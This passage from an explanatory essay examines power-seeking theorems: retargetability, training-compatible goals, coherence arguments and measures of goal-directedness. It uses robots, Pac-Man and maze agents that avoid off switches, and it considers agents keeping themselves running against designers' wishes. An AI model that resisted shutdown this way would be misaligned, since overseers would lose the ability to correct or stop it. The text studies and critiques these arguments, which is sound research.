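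Having more options isn't quite enough, however. Suppose that going right now lets Pac-Man choose between two gambles instead of two fruits. One gives a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other reverses the odds. He still has two options on the right and one on the left. But if the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, a maximizer now prefers death under four of the six ways of assigning them. When death is worth 9, for example, the better gamble is worth only 7. To rule out such cases, the theorem requires B to contain copies of A. If A is certain death, B must contain outcomes that Pac-Man can reach with equal certainty.

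Some procedures are not retargetable at all, such as one that sends Pac-Man to the ghost whatever his utilities are. Imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy demonstrations, is similar because the agent doesn't receive a reward function that could be changed. Changing the demonstrations would change what the agent does, but people choose demonstrations for a purpose, and there is no reason to expect them to show every possible outcome equally often.

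At the other extreme, a Pac-Man who always takes the cherry meets the definition trivially, because no setting makes him favour death and so there is nothing to redirect. He survives under every setting because of the rule he happens to have, so the theorem adds nothing to what we already knew about him.

### Choosing actions and choosing outcomes

In the Pac-Man examples, a rule picks an ending and that ending then happens. A real player has to press buttons to reach an ending, and this makes a large difference. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game. The player starts on a platform and can jump or go up, down, left or right. Going down takes it down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it takes the ladder at once.

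The player could give each of the five actions a number and take the action with the highest. If we shuffle five different numbers among the actions, "down" has the highest in a fifth of the arrangements, and the player dies in the rest. The player could instead give each final outcome a number and do whatever leads to the highest. If death is one outcome and there are 99 others beyond the ladder, the player takes the ladder in 99 out of 100 arrangements. The theorem applies to both methods, but it predicts death when the player chooses among actions and survival when it chooses among outcomes.

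Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. A driver who picks an address at random still has to stay on the road. A Pac-Man player who presses random buttons soon runs into a ghost. If he needs ten correct turns to get past the ghosts and chooses among four directions each time, he has about a one in a million chance of surviving. If he instead picks one of the three endings at random and knows how to reach it, he survives two times in three.

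This matters for heuristics, which pick actions directly. The two-line card that the robot in the lobby followed is a very small set of heuristics. If we fill in the card at random, half of the possible cards have the robot press the off switch. If we instead pick one of the four lasting outcomes at random and write a card that leads there, only a quarter of those cards do. The robot follows its card the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from how we chose the card.

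So the theorem gives no reason to expect that an arbitrary collection of heuristics will keep an agent running. Turner and Tadepalli accept this. They list retargetability over actions as a case where their results are less worrying, and add that this kind of retargetability also seems less useful in practice.

A represented goal doesn't guarantee survival either. Suppose the corridor robot with a memory slot starts between the small coin and the switch-off plate. The large coin lies beyond the plate, and a side passage now goes around the plate. The robot gets the small coin if that is its target, but it steps on the plate if its target is the plate or the large coin, so it is switched off under two of the three targets. A patient robot that simulates routes would use the side passage to reach the large coin. If we assigned three different utilities to the three outcomes, this robot would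 be switched off under only a third of the assignments.

We can change the memory-slot robot's target as easily as the simulating robot's utilities. But the theorem is about where the agent ends up, so a change of target only counts if the agent can reach the new one. A robot can meet this condition by searching for a route, but it could also have learned a safe route to each target and not need to compare routes when it acts.

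### Retargeting the training process

If what matters is how someone chose the card, a training process could make that choice. It takes a reward function and returns a policy. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of this process, and power-seeking as a property of the policies it produces. The setting θ is now the reward function, and f(A | θ) is the probability that training with θ produces a policy that leads to A. To retarget the process, we swap some of the rewards and train again from scratch. The finished policy doesn't have to be redirectable, and it could be as simple as the robot's card.

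Turner gives a small example of tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimate of each action's value and updates it after every try. The agent can go up for candy, right for chocolate, or down for a hug. One of these outcomes has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The agent gets 100 tries. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability, ε, it tries one of the others. Every estimate starts at −100, so untried actions look worse than those the agent has tried.

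Training can fail only if the agent never tries the rewarded action. The agent misses that action with probability 2/3 on the first try and 1 − ε/2 on each later try, so it misses every time with probability (2/3)(1 − ε/2)⁹⁹, or about 0.4% if ε is 0.1. So if we move the reward to another outcome and train again, the new policy almost always goes there. Two of the three possible reward functions produce agents that go to the candy or the chocolate, and the third produces agents that go to the hug. The finished policy is just "go up", "go right" or "go down".

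The result can fail if one outcome is much harder to find. Suppose there are a trillion actions, only two of which lead to chocolate. Half of the rest lead to candy and half to a hug. If the agent tried 100 actions at random, its chance of finding the chocolate would be about one in five billion. Rewarding chocolate therefore has almost no effect on training, and the agent is equally likely to end up with candy or a hug. Of the three reward functions, one now leads to the hug, one leads to the candy, and one is a coin toss between them. The two-to-one advantage has disappeared, even though the agent can still physically reach all three outcomes.

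Turner states the general condition as a training retargetability criterion. Suppose that training with the reward function *u* leads to A with a certain probability. We then exchange the rewards of A and one of its copies in B, and train again. The new training has to lead to that copy with at least the same probability:

f(A | *u*) ≤ f(φ·A | φ·*u*)

If this holds for *n* copies and for every reward function under consideration, at least *n* times as many of those reward functions favour B as favour A. The condition is an inequality, so it allows a training process to be biased towards B but not against it. In the example with a trillion actions, rewarding the hug in training almost always leads to the hug, but rewarding the chocolate almost never leads to the chocolate, so the condition fails. Engineers can test the condition in a simulation by swapping the rewards, retraining the agent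 and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to Montezuma's Revenge. The player can collect keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key, which the player needs to get out. Turner and Tadepalli consider reward functions that assign a value to each kind of item and base the reward on what the player is holding at the end.

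An ideal maximizer that can reach the whole level has one item available inside the first room and three outside it. Swapping the key's value with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet gives three ways to redirect the player out of the room, so at least three times as many reward functions lead the player to leave as to stay. This orbit is more realistic than one made by shuffling rewards among separate game screens, because people might write a reward function that values swords above keys, while most of the shuffled rewards would look like random noise.

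Whether a learning algorithm has the same tendency depends on how well it explores. DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, scored zero on this game in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the key. If so, it never received a reward for any item, so no choice of item values would have trained it to leave the room. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword. If it stayed in the first room when the key was worth more than the sword, swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword.

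Go-Explore, an algorithm that records how to return to places it has found and explores further from there, can solve the game. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect it to be much more retargetable. They infer this from other people's tests of the algorithms, and did not themselves train either algorithm on a range of reward functions.

They suspect the pattern is general. A training method is useful if it can produce agents for many different tasks, which requires its results to change when the reward changes. So as training methods improve, more reward functions should produce agents that do what many tasks require, including staying in operation. In 2022 they thought training an agent for a task was not yet dangerous, because agents could not learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. On this view, better training would remove that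 limit and the safety it provided.

However, Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that these results, like the earlier theorem, are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about gaining power over people.

### From many training runs to one agent

The theorem compares the results of many possible training runs, but any given agent comes from only one of them. If an engineer trains a robot for the lobby and assigns the highest reward to being off, we should expect the robot to press the switch, even though most other assignments of the same rewards would have produced a robot that avoids it.

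Thorstad makes a related objection, which he calls designer neutrality. We want to know what will happen given the choices that designers actually make, and we can't learn this from a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers. He thinks the theorem shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Choosing a good reward function may be hard, but he says that people have to argue for this rather than assume it.

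We can account for what we know about designers when we apply the theorem, because it requires the shuffled settings to be among those under consideration. If the engineer only ever uses the six assignments in which being off has the highest reward, every exchange that would make a robot avoid the switch leads to an assignment the engineer would never use, so the theorem no longer predicts that the robots will avoid the switch. The theorem is more informative when designers use the same training process for many different tasks, as they do with general-purpose systems, because they then use many of the possible settings. They still won't use them all equally often, so we can't read the ratio as a probability.

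Knowing the reward function isn't always enough to predict how a trained agent will behave. In CoinRun, the coin and the wall were always together during training, so a reward for reaching the wall instead of the coin would probably have produced the same agent. The training therefore produced a capable agent but was not retargetable between the coin and the wall in the new levels, where the two were apart.

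The same problem arises with an off switch that never appeared in training, because the reward for being off then has no effect on the policy. Turner and Tadepalli's argument therefore predicts how agents will respond to a new off switch only if changing the rewards they did receive in training would change that response.

They suggest how this could happen in more advanced agents. They speculate that after enough training, an agent may be optimizing "internally represented goals" over its model of the world, and that different reward functions would give it different goals. They compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably reinforce other activities and so change the person's priorities. Such an agent could apply its goal to an off switch it had never seen, work out that being off would prevent it from reaching the goal, and avoid the switch. The reward function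 would then affect its behavior in situations where it had never received a reward.

Turner and Tadepalli present this as speculation and say that their prediction about advanced agents holds only insofar as the speculation is right. In a footnote, they acknowledge using "reward function" loosely, as if it described a trained agent's goals, and mention Turner's argument that reward is not what a trained agent optimizes for. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, cites this argument as a reason for caution about power-seeking theorems in general. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies retargetability to the goals an agent might have learned.

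A represented goal is still only one way to meet the criterion. If training included many kinds of off switch, and agents lost reward whenever they were off, training could produce heuristics for avoiding off switches under most reward functions. The theorem would also cover agents that rely on those heuristics.

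## Does it hold for an agent that learned its goal in training?

Training narrows the goals an agent could have. A robot trained for a million runs to fetch coins is unlikely to have learned to avoid them, so a theorem that shuffles rewards freely counts many goals that the robot probably doesn't have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar therefore shuffle only the rewards that training left open. They conclude that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent that has learned a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

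### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar divide the possible states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions that would make the agent's action optimal in each state it visited, and they assume the agent has learned one of them.

In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. The same actions maximise both as long as the coin is at the end. The set also includes much stranger goals, such as a reward function that matches the designers' in every training level but gives a million points for standing still whenever the coin is somewhere else. The agent never visited such a level in training, so its training behaviour doesn't rule this goal out.

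For the same reason, we can swap the rewards of two unseen states and still have a training-compatible goal. This lets Krakovna and Kramar apply the retargetability theorem, which requires the settings under consideration to include every shuffled setting.

### Swapping rewards at an off switch

Suppose a trained robot arrives in a building it has never seen. It can press a switch that turns it off and ends the run, or it can walk to a room, arriving on its fifth step, and stay there. Its learned goal gives a reward of 7 for being off, 1 for every step in the room, and 0 for the steps on the way.

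To compare the two, Krakovna and Kramar use the room's expected discounted visit count, which adds up the steps the robot will spend there and gives less weight to later ones. For a room that the robot reaches at step 5 and never leaves, the count is γ⁴/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this makes the room worth 6.56, while being off is worth 7. (Both values should be multiplied by γ once more, but that doesn't affect the comparison.) The robot therefore presses the switch.

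If we swap the two rewards, being off is worth 1 and the room is worth 7 × 6.56, or about 45.9, so the robot goes to the room. Its behaviour in training fits both goals equally well. But the swap doesn't change the decision of an impatient robot with γ = 0.5, for which the visit count is only 0.125:

| Learned goal | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for off, 1 for the room | off 7, room 6.56: presses the switch | off 7, room 0.125: presses the switch |
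| 1 for off, 7 for the room | off 1, room 45.9: goes to the room | off 1, room 0.875: presses the switch |

The proof requires a visit count above 1, because then the robot can still prefer the switch only if being off has a higher reward than the room, and moving that higher reward to the room makes the room the better choice. For a room at step 5, the count exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.72. At γ = 0.9, any room that the robot can reach within 22 steps and then stay in meets the condition. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

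If *n* rooms meet the condition, each goal that favours the switch can be turned into *n* different goals that favour avoiding it. So among the goals that favour one option over the other, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) favour avoiding shutdown. That minimum is half with one room, three quarters with three, and 90% with nine. The share can be higher, because some goals favour the room both before and after the swap. For example, the patient robot never presses the switch when the rewards are 5 for off and 1 for the room.

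### The assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for further work on how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal. They define this as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, and treat it as equivalent to a reward function.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
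- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative. If being off had a reward of −1 and each step in the room had −2, the patient robot would press the switch both before and after the swap, because staying on would keep costing it points. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a training reward of this kind, which took 0.1 from their maze agents for each step that didn't reach the goal.
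- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The argument also depends on several conditions that are not in this list. The off state must be new to the agent, since training with off switches could have restricted the reward for being off. The agent must also receive the reward for being off only once. The robot in the lobby collected it at every step, which would make being off count for 10 at γ = 0.9, more than the room's 6.56. With rewards of 20 for off and 19 for the room, the switch would then be better both before and after the swap. The new building should also be out of reach during training. If a door had led there, a large enough reward inside could have made going through it better than what the robot did in training, and the goal would no longer be training-compatible.

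Finally, the agent must act optimally for its learned goal in a place it has never seen, so it needs to know what its actions will do there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that we can't always infer whether it knows this from its behaviour in training, even if we know its goal. Their example is a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI could have either of two models of how the treatments work, both consistent with everything it observed in training. In one model, the treatments have expected utilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for the new patients, so the AI would choose the second. In the other, they have 0.8 and 0.4, so it would choose the first. Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions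 under which an observer can rule out some of an agent's choices. These conditions are easier to meet if the new circumstances were common in training, but Krakovna and Kramar's robot is in a building that was absent from its training.

### Does training pick goals evenly?

The *n*/(*n* + 1) result counts goals. It gives the probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown only if training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects this assumption. He argues, as in his example of the old lady, that the number of bad options hardly affects what an agent will do if it has learned elsewhere not to choose them. He adds that leading AI systems learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. Similarly, an agent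 could apply what it learned from similar situations to a new off switch.

He also points out that it isn't clear what it would mean to draw evenly from infinitely many reward functions. There is no way to pick a number from the whole number line with every number equally likely. He suggests one could limit the size of the rewards and round them, which leaves a finite set.

The argument still has some force if training makes some goals more likely than others. Suppose training makes each goal that favours the switch *k* times as likely as each of the goals we get from it by swapping. The guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown then falls from *n*/(*n* + 1) to *n*/(*n* + *k*). With nine rooms, it is 47% if *k* is 10 and about 8% if *k* is 100. So Thorstad's objection is decisive only if training strongly favours goals that accept shutdown.

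Training could also favour the opposite. The CoinRun agent applied what it had learned to new levels quite consistently, but it had learned the wrong thing. An agent that training has always rewarded for finishing tasks, and never for stopping when asked, might finish the task even when asked to stop. Thorstad accepts that too little experience of shutdown requests in training might be a real concern, but replies that the theorem provides no evidence for it, because its model leaves out everything an agent might learn about unseen states from the ones it has visited. This seems right, but it means that rejecting the even draw leaves the probability of avoiding shutdown unknown rather than showing that it is low.

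Experiments with small agents suggest that training is much more likely to produce some goals than others. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They then gave each object a score based on some of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often.

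This supports the assumption that trained agents behave as if they rank outcomes, even in situations that training didn't cover. A ranking drawn at random would be just as consistent, so the consistency isn't evidence against an even draw. The agents' particular preferences are. They tended to choose objects that shared features with the ones they had trained on, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

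Chance does play some part. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and its training levels. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem. But when they repeated the training on a plain black background and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could have learned to find the yellow line through either colour. Training may therefore select more or less at random among a few features that came with the reward, which is very different from selecting at random among all the reward functions that fit.

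### Avoiding shutdown without a goal

We can also drop the assumption that the agent has a goal. Suppose that in any unseen state, an agent picks at random from four actions, one of which shuts it down. (This example is not from Krakovna and Kramar's paper.) The agent avoids shutdown on the first step with probability 3/4. If the other three actions lead to three rooms that meet the theorem's condition, an agent with an evenly drawn goal also avoids shutdown on that step with probability at least 3/4. So avoiding shutdown once tells us little about whether an agent has a goal.

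The results are very different if the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. An agent whose fixed goal favours staying on will make the same choice every time, while the random agent risks shutdown at each step:

| Choices in a row | Random actions: still on | Evenly drawn goal: still on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | at least 75% |
| 2 | 56% | at least 75% |
| 5 | 24% | at least 75% |
| 10 | 5.6% | at least 75% |

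Networks without goals may still be hard to shut down, because real heuristics are not random. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that a trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent acting at random, and most of their agents stayed competent when offered a red line and a yellow gem. A fixed heuristic also produces the same action whenever the agent observes the same thing. If a network happens to go left in a new room and the switch is on the right, it will keep avoiding the switch as long as the room looks the same.

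Persistence is better evidence if the situation changes. Suppose the switch looks different and is in a different place each time, and the network's responses are unrelated. If each response has a 3/4 chance of avoiding the switch, the network again has less than a 6% chance of avoiding ten switches in a row. An agent that avoids all ten probably has something that connects its responses. This could be a goal it couldn't achieve if it were off, but it could also be a learned rule for keeping away from switches.

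### Turner's criticism and Krakovna's reply

Krakovna and Kramar build on Turner's theorems, but Turner thought their assumptions described trained networks poorly. He saw no good reason to expect a trained network to contain anything like a reward function and to maximize the discounted sum of its values. Krakovna agreed that it was a strong assumption that the agent learns a training-compatible goal, and that this might not hold. Turner replied that the assumption was already known to be a bad approximation for some trained agents.

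Turner's evidence came from a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. In new mazes, the network tended to go to that corner and then look for cheese. Turner said he had predicted this from the informal idea that networks develop motivations related to whatever regularly accompanied their rewards.

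If we draw a goal evenly from those compatible with training, we should hardly expect this behaviour, because the goal could put the reward anywhere in a new maze, such as only on the bottom left square. As a rough estimate, suppose that each new maze has 15 × 15 squares and that the agent's favourite square is equally likely to be any of them. That square would be in the top right block in one maze out of nine, and in ten mazes in a row about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Turner accepted that we can nearly always find some reward function that fits a network's behaviour afterwards, but he argued that this doesn't help us predict the behaviour.

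Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set doesn't let us predict how a network will generalize, but she argued that we can still predict power-seeking. In a building with nine rooms, we couldn't predict from an even draw which room the robot would choose, but we could expect it to avoid the switch at least nine times out of ten.

She is right that a general prediction can be reliable when a more specific one isn't. But the 90% figure assumes the same even draw that would make the network's behaviour in the mazes extremely unlikely. If that assumption gives wrong predictions about where networks go in new mazes, we have little reason to trust its predictions about off switches.

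Krakovna also gave a reply that doesn't rely on the even draw. She thought that Turner's "motivations" could count as training-compatible goals in a broader sense, and that agents with such motivations would tend to seek power because power-seeking is associated with many kinds of reward. This argument is plausible, but it is about what agents experience in training, and the theorem doesn't establish it. Turner accepted that power-seeking follows from Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, but he didn't think the theorem gave a valid reason to expect it in practice. He still considered it reasonably likely, and he expected instrumental convergence from agents whose goals consist of many context-dependent influences.

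Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the proof doesn't use the internal representations that the paper assumes. It only requires the agent to behave optimally in the new situation for some training-compatible reward function. Krakovna agreed, and said she hadn't meant that a network explicitly stores a number for each outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly require a represented goal, but it does require the agent to act consistently for a single reward function in situations where training never shaped its behaviour.

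## Is it enough that an agent behaves as if it had a goal?

The participant who noticed that Krakovna and Kramar's proof doesn't use internal representations thought this reflected a general feature of utility functions. An agent's choices can be consistent with a utility function that no part of the agent stores or calculates. The participant compared this to the total momentum of two colliding balls, which is conserved even if the balls are labeled with the wrong figures. Similarly, a network might contain a part that looks like a record of its goals and still act consistently for some other goal.

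The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view of goals in general. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it as the claim that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He accepted that a system may contain representations, but he thought an internal state counts as one only because of its role in behaviour that we can already predict by treating the system as an agent. On his view, we wouldn't have to find a goal inside a network before saying that it had one.

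If Dennett is right, an instrumental convergence argument needs only the premise that we can predict advanced AI systems well by treating them as pursuing goals. Coherence arguments try to derive something like this premise from the fact that the systems are capable.

### Coherence arguments

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It swaps its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. It now has what it started with and is three pennies poorer.

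John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility (the average of the utilities weighted by probability). One of the conditions rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The coherence argument is that a very capable AI system wouldn't let anyone exploit it, so it would meet the conditions and behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

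Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, objects that no theorem shows that an agent whose preferences can't be described with a utility function is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed only which preferences can be described that way.

The philosopher Adam Bales rejects every step of the argument. An agent that violates continuity, one of the four conditions, might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster and still pay a penny to avoid a risk of 0.01% or less. That may be odd, but nobody can use it to guarantee that the agent loses.

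Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation altogether. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol run a company by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are circular even if each member's are consistent, yet many companies with voting boards do well in competitive markets. Circular preferences do no harm unless someone can exploit them, and the effort of removing them all might be better put into, say, learning how the stock market works. Bales would conclude at most that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems some way towards maximizing expected utility.

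His last objection matters most for instrumental convergence. Even if we knew that an AI system would behave like an expected-utility maximizer, we couldn't infer anything about what it would do.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection earlier. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of what happens, including the agent's own actions. Some such function always rates the actual history above every other, as AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* Even a robot that just twitches, one of Shah's examples, maximizes a function of this kind.

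Suppose such a robot starts on square 3 of the five-square corridor and follows a card that reads "left, right, left, right". We can define a utility function that gives one point for every move that matches the card. The robot scores 4, and the other 15 sequences of four moves score less, so the robot maximizes this function.

An off switch makes the construction slightly harder. If we put a switch-off plate on square 2, the robot steps on it at once and scores only 1. It could have scored 3 by going right on the first move and following the card after that, because it would then have stayed clear of the plate. To repair the function, we stop giving points after the first move that doesn't match:

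| What the robot does | One point per matching move | Points stop at the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Left, onto the plate | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right, left, right | 3 | 0 |

Stepping on the plate is now optimal. We can build a utility function like this for any other card, so each of the 16 possible cards is optimal for some utility function. With the plate on square 2, 10 of the cards get the robot switched off and six don't. Knowing that a robot maximizes some utility function therefore doesn't help us guess whether it will avoid the plate.

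Shah argues that intelligence doesn't change this in principle. A system could contain an excellent model of the world and still twitch, if the model didn't influence its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system. But then our reason for expecting AI systems to have goals is a fact about what people build, and we can't derive it from a theorem about rational choice.

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that reinforcement learning scores what an agent brings about, so training would remove a habit of running in wasteful circles, even if some strange utility function would justify it. This is a good reply, but it adds a premise about training. One critic illustrated the need for that premise with a class of teenagers who play a pretend stock market and care only about making the prices show their favourite numbers. They would pass up easy profits all the time. Another participant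 answered that these players would soon run out of money, and that coherent traders would then dominate the market. Markets do remove players who lose money, but whether AI training selects as strongly for agents that care about outcomes is an empirical question.

Katja Grace defends a more modest claim in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. If an agent already cares about some things, it does best by giving them consistent values and maximizing the expected total. Coherence could make a partly goal-directed agent more goal-directed, though it wouldn't give goals to an agent that had none.

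### What would make convergence follow?

The theorems in the earlier sections avoid this triviality because their reward functions depend on the agent's state, such as being in the kitchen or switched off, and not on whether its moves match a card. A useful behavioural definition needs a similar restriction to outcomes. In an empty corridor, we couldn't tell the twitching robot from one that tries to twitch as many times as possible. But if an engineer comes to unplug them, the first robot twitches until the power fails, while the second has a reason to stop the engineer.

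It also matters which outcomes the goal covers. The behavior of modern chess programs fits the goal of winning extremely well, but they don't try to take memory from other programs to play better, as Omohundro's chess robot would. They compare positions on a board, and the computer they run on isn't part of any position. Bales mentions a broader goal: one unit of utility for each chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An agent with that goal would have much more use for survival and resources.

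The goal must also stay the same from one situation to the next. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object maximizes some utility function, but argues that if it is a good idea to model something as a maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. This excludes the twitching robot, which we can predict more easily from its card. In *Exactly which objection are you talking about here?*, Shah agrees that calling a system an expected-utility maximizer is no longer an empty claim if we know what it would do in situations other than its current one. Arghal and colleagues found some stability of this kind in their maze agent, which performed just as well when they transformed the mazes without making them harder.

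Finally, the agent has to overcome obstacles it hasn't met before. The corridor robot with a memory slot pursues the same outcome wherever we put the large coin, but it still steps on the plate.

If an agent meets all these conditions, convergence follows almost by definition. An agent that reliably brings about an outcome despite new obstacles will avoid being switched off whenever that would prevent the outcome. It is harder to show that a real system meets the conditions.

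### Probable and predictive

Shah proposes a test for any definition of an AI system's "objective". The definition should be probable, meaning that we have a good argument that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense. It should also be predictive, meaning that if we know a system has such an objective and how it behaved in training, we can predict important parts of its behaviour in new situations. He finds that the obvious definitions each fail one half of the test:

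| What "the objective" refers to | Probable? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function used in training | Yes | No |
| A measure inside the network that scores outcomes for a search | No | Yes |
| Anything inside the network that loosely resembles optimization | Yes | No |
| Any function that fits the behaviour in every situation | Yes | No |
| A simple function that fits the behaviour in every situation | No | Yes |
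| Any function that fits the behaviour in training | Yes | No |

A "no" under "probable" means Shah knows of no strong argument for expecting such an objective, though he still considers some of these possibilities plausible. The last row covers the training-compatible goals that Krakovna and Kramar used.

Choosing the simplest function that fits the training behaviour may not solve the problem with that row, Shah argues, because several candidates may be about equally simple. Suppose a robot learns to escape from mazes whose walls are all connected. It might plan a route to the exit, or it might keep its right hand on the wall, which always works in such mazes. If it then starts beside a free-standing block of wall, the planner gets out, but the wall-follower may circle the block forever.

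A critic objected that the same test would stop us from talking about people's goals, even though doing so often helps us predict what they will do. Shah answered that when we say Alice is trying to advance her career, everyone understands that she won't sacrifice everything else to it. We also have introspection and long experience of other people to draw on, but neither helps much with a new kind of AI system. The critic thought instrumental convergence would survive such qualifications. It might, but Thorstad's objection about robbing a bank would then apply to AI systems too.

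### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision with *n* available actions:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log *p*β(action) − log(1/*n*)]

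Here *p*β(action) is the probability that a model agent would take the action that the real agent takes. The model agent follows the Boltzmann rule from the Pac-Man example, with each utility multiplied by β. It acts at random if β is 0 and always takes the best action if β is infinite. Trying every β allows for agents that pursue a goal with limited skill.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The model predicts the mouse best when it assigns an 80% probability to the mouse going towards the cheese, which happens at β = log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

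We can use the formula to compare this perfect mouse with one that always goes left:

| How often the cheese is on the left | Always goes left | Always goes to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the cheese is always on the left, the scores are identical. Similarly, nobody could have told from the CoinRun training levels whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations under study, so the score can change when the situations do.

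The result also depends on what we let the goal refer to. If it can refer to actions, every agent that doesn't act at random gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, which is the same problem as with the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the goal. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and others estimates the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device", and it addresses the problem by giving complicated utility functions less weight.

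MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff, with wind that sometimes pushed them towards the edge. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. Even optimal agents now scored lower, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of pursuing it. But when the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the moves, the scores stayed high. The agents always headed for the nearest target squares, so they appeared to be pursuing a narrower goal than the one they were optimal for.

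A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts it well. The mouse may be competently avoiding cheese or incompetently seeking it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) shows that this ambiguity is general. If we don't know how rational an agent is, watching it in more environments won't tell us what it wants.

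Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a mouse in a place with no cheese. Every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese there, so a wandering mouse is doing as well as possible. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, but they point out that 0 is also the highest score available to it. This seems harmless if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, since we can't learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it where there is none. Their example with two mice is more troubling. If both are after the same cheese, one may walk away from it because it can't smell well or because it is bluffing. To find out which, we have to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. They conclude that such a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

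They also criticize MEG for confusing the pursuit of a goal with the ability to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by estimating a model's abilities from subtasks, then checking whether the model fully uses them in a larger task. Most of the language models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Such a model might be able to get past an obstacle and still not do it.

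### Meeting the conditions without a represented goal

None of the conditions for convergence depends on what is inside an agent, so a long enough card listing moves could meet them all. Imagine a room of 10 × 10 squares, each free or blocked. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, or about 10³⁰, and a card listing the right moves for each would make a robot behave exactly as if it were planning. But nobody could store such a card, so a real system has to produce the right moves from something far smaller.

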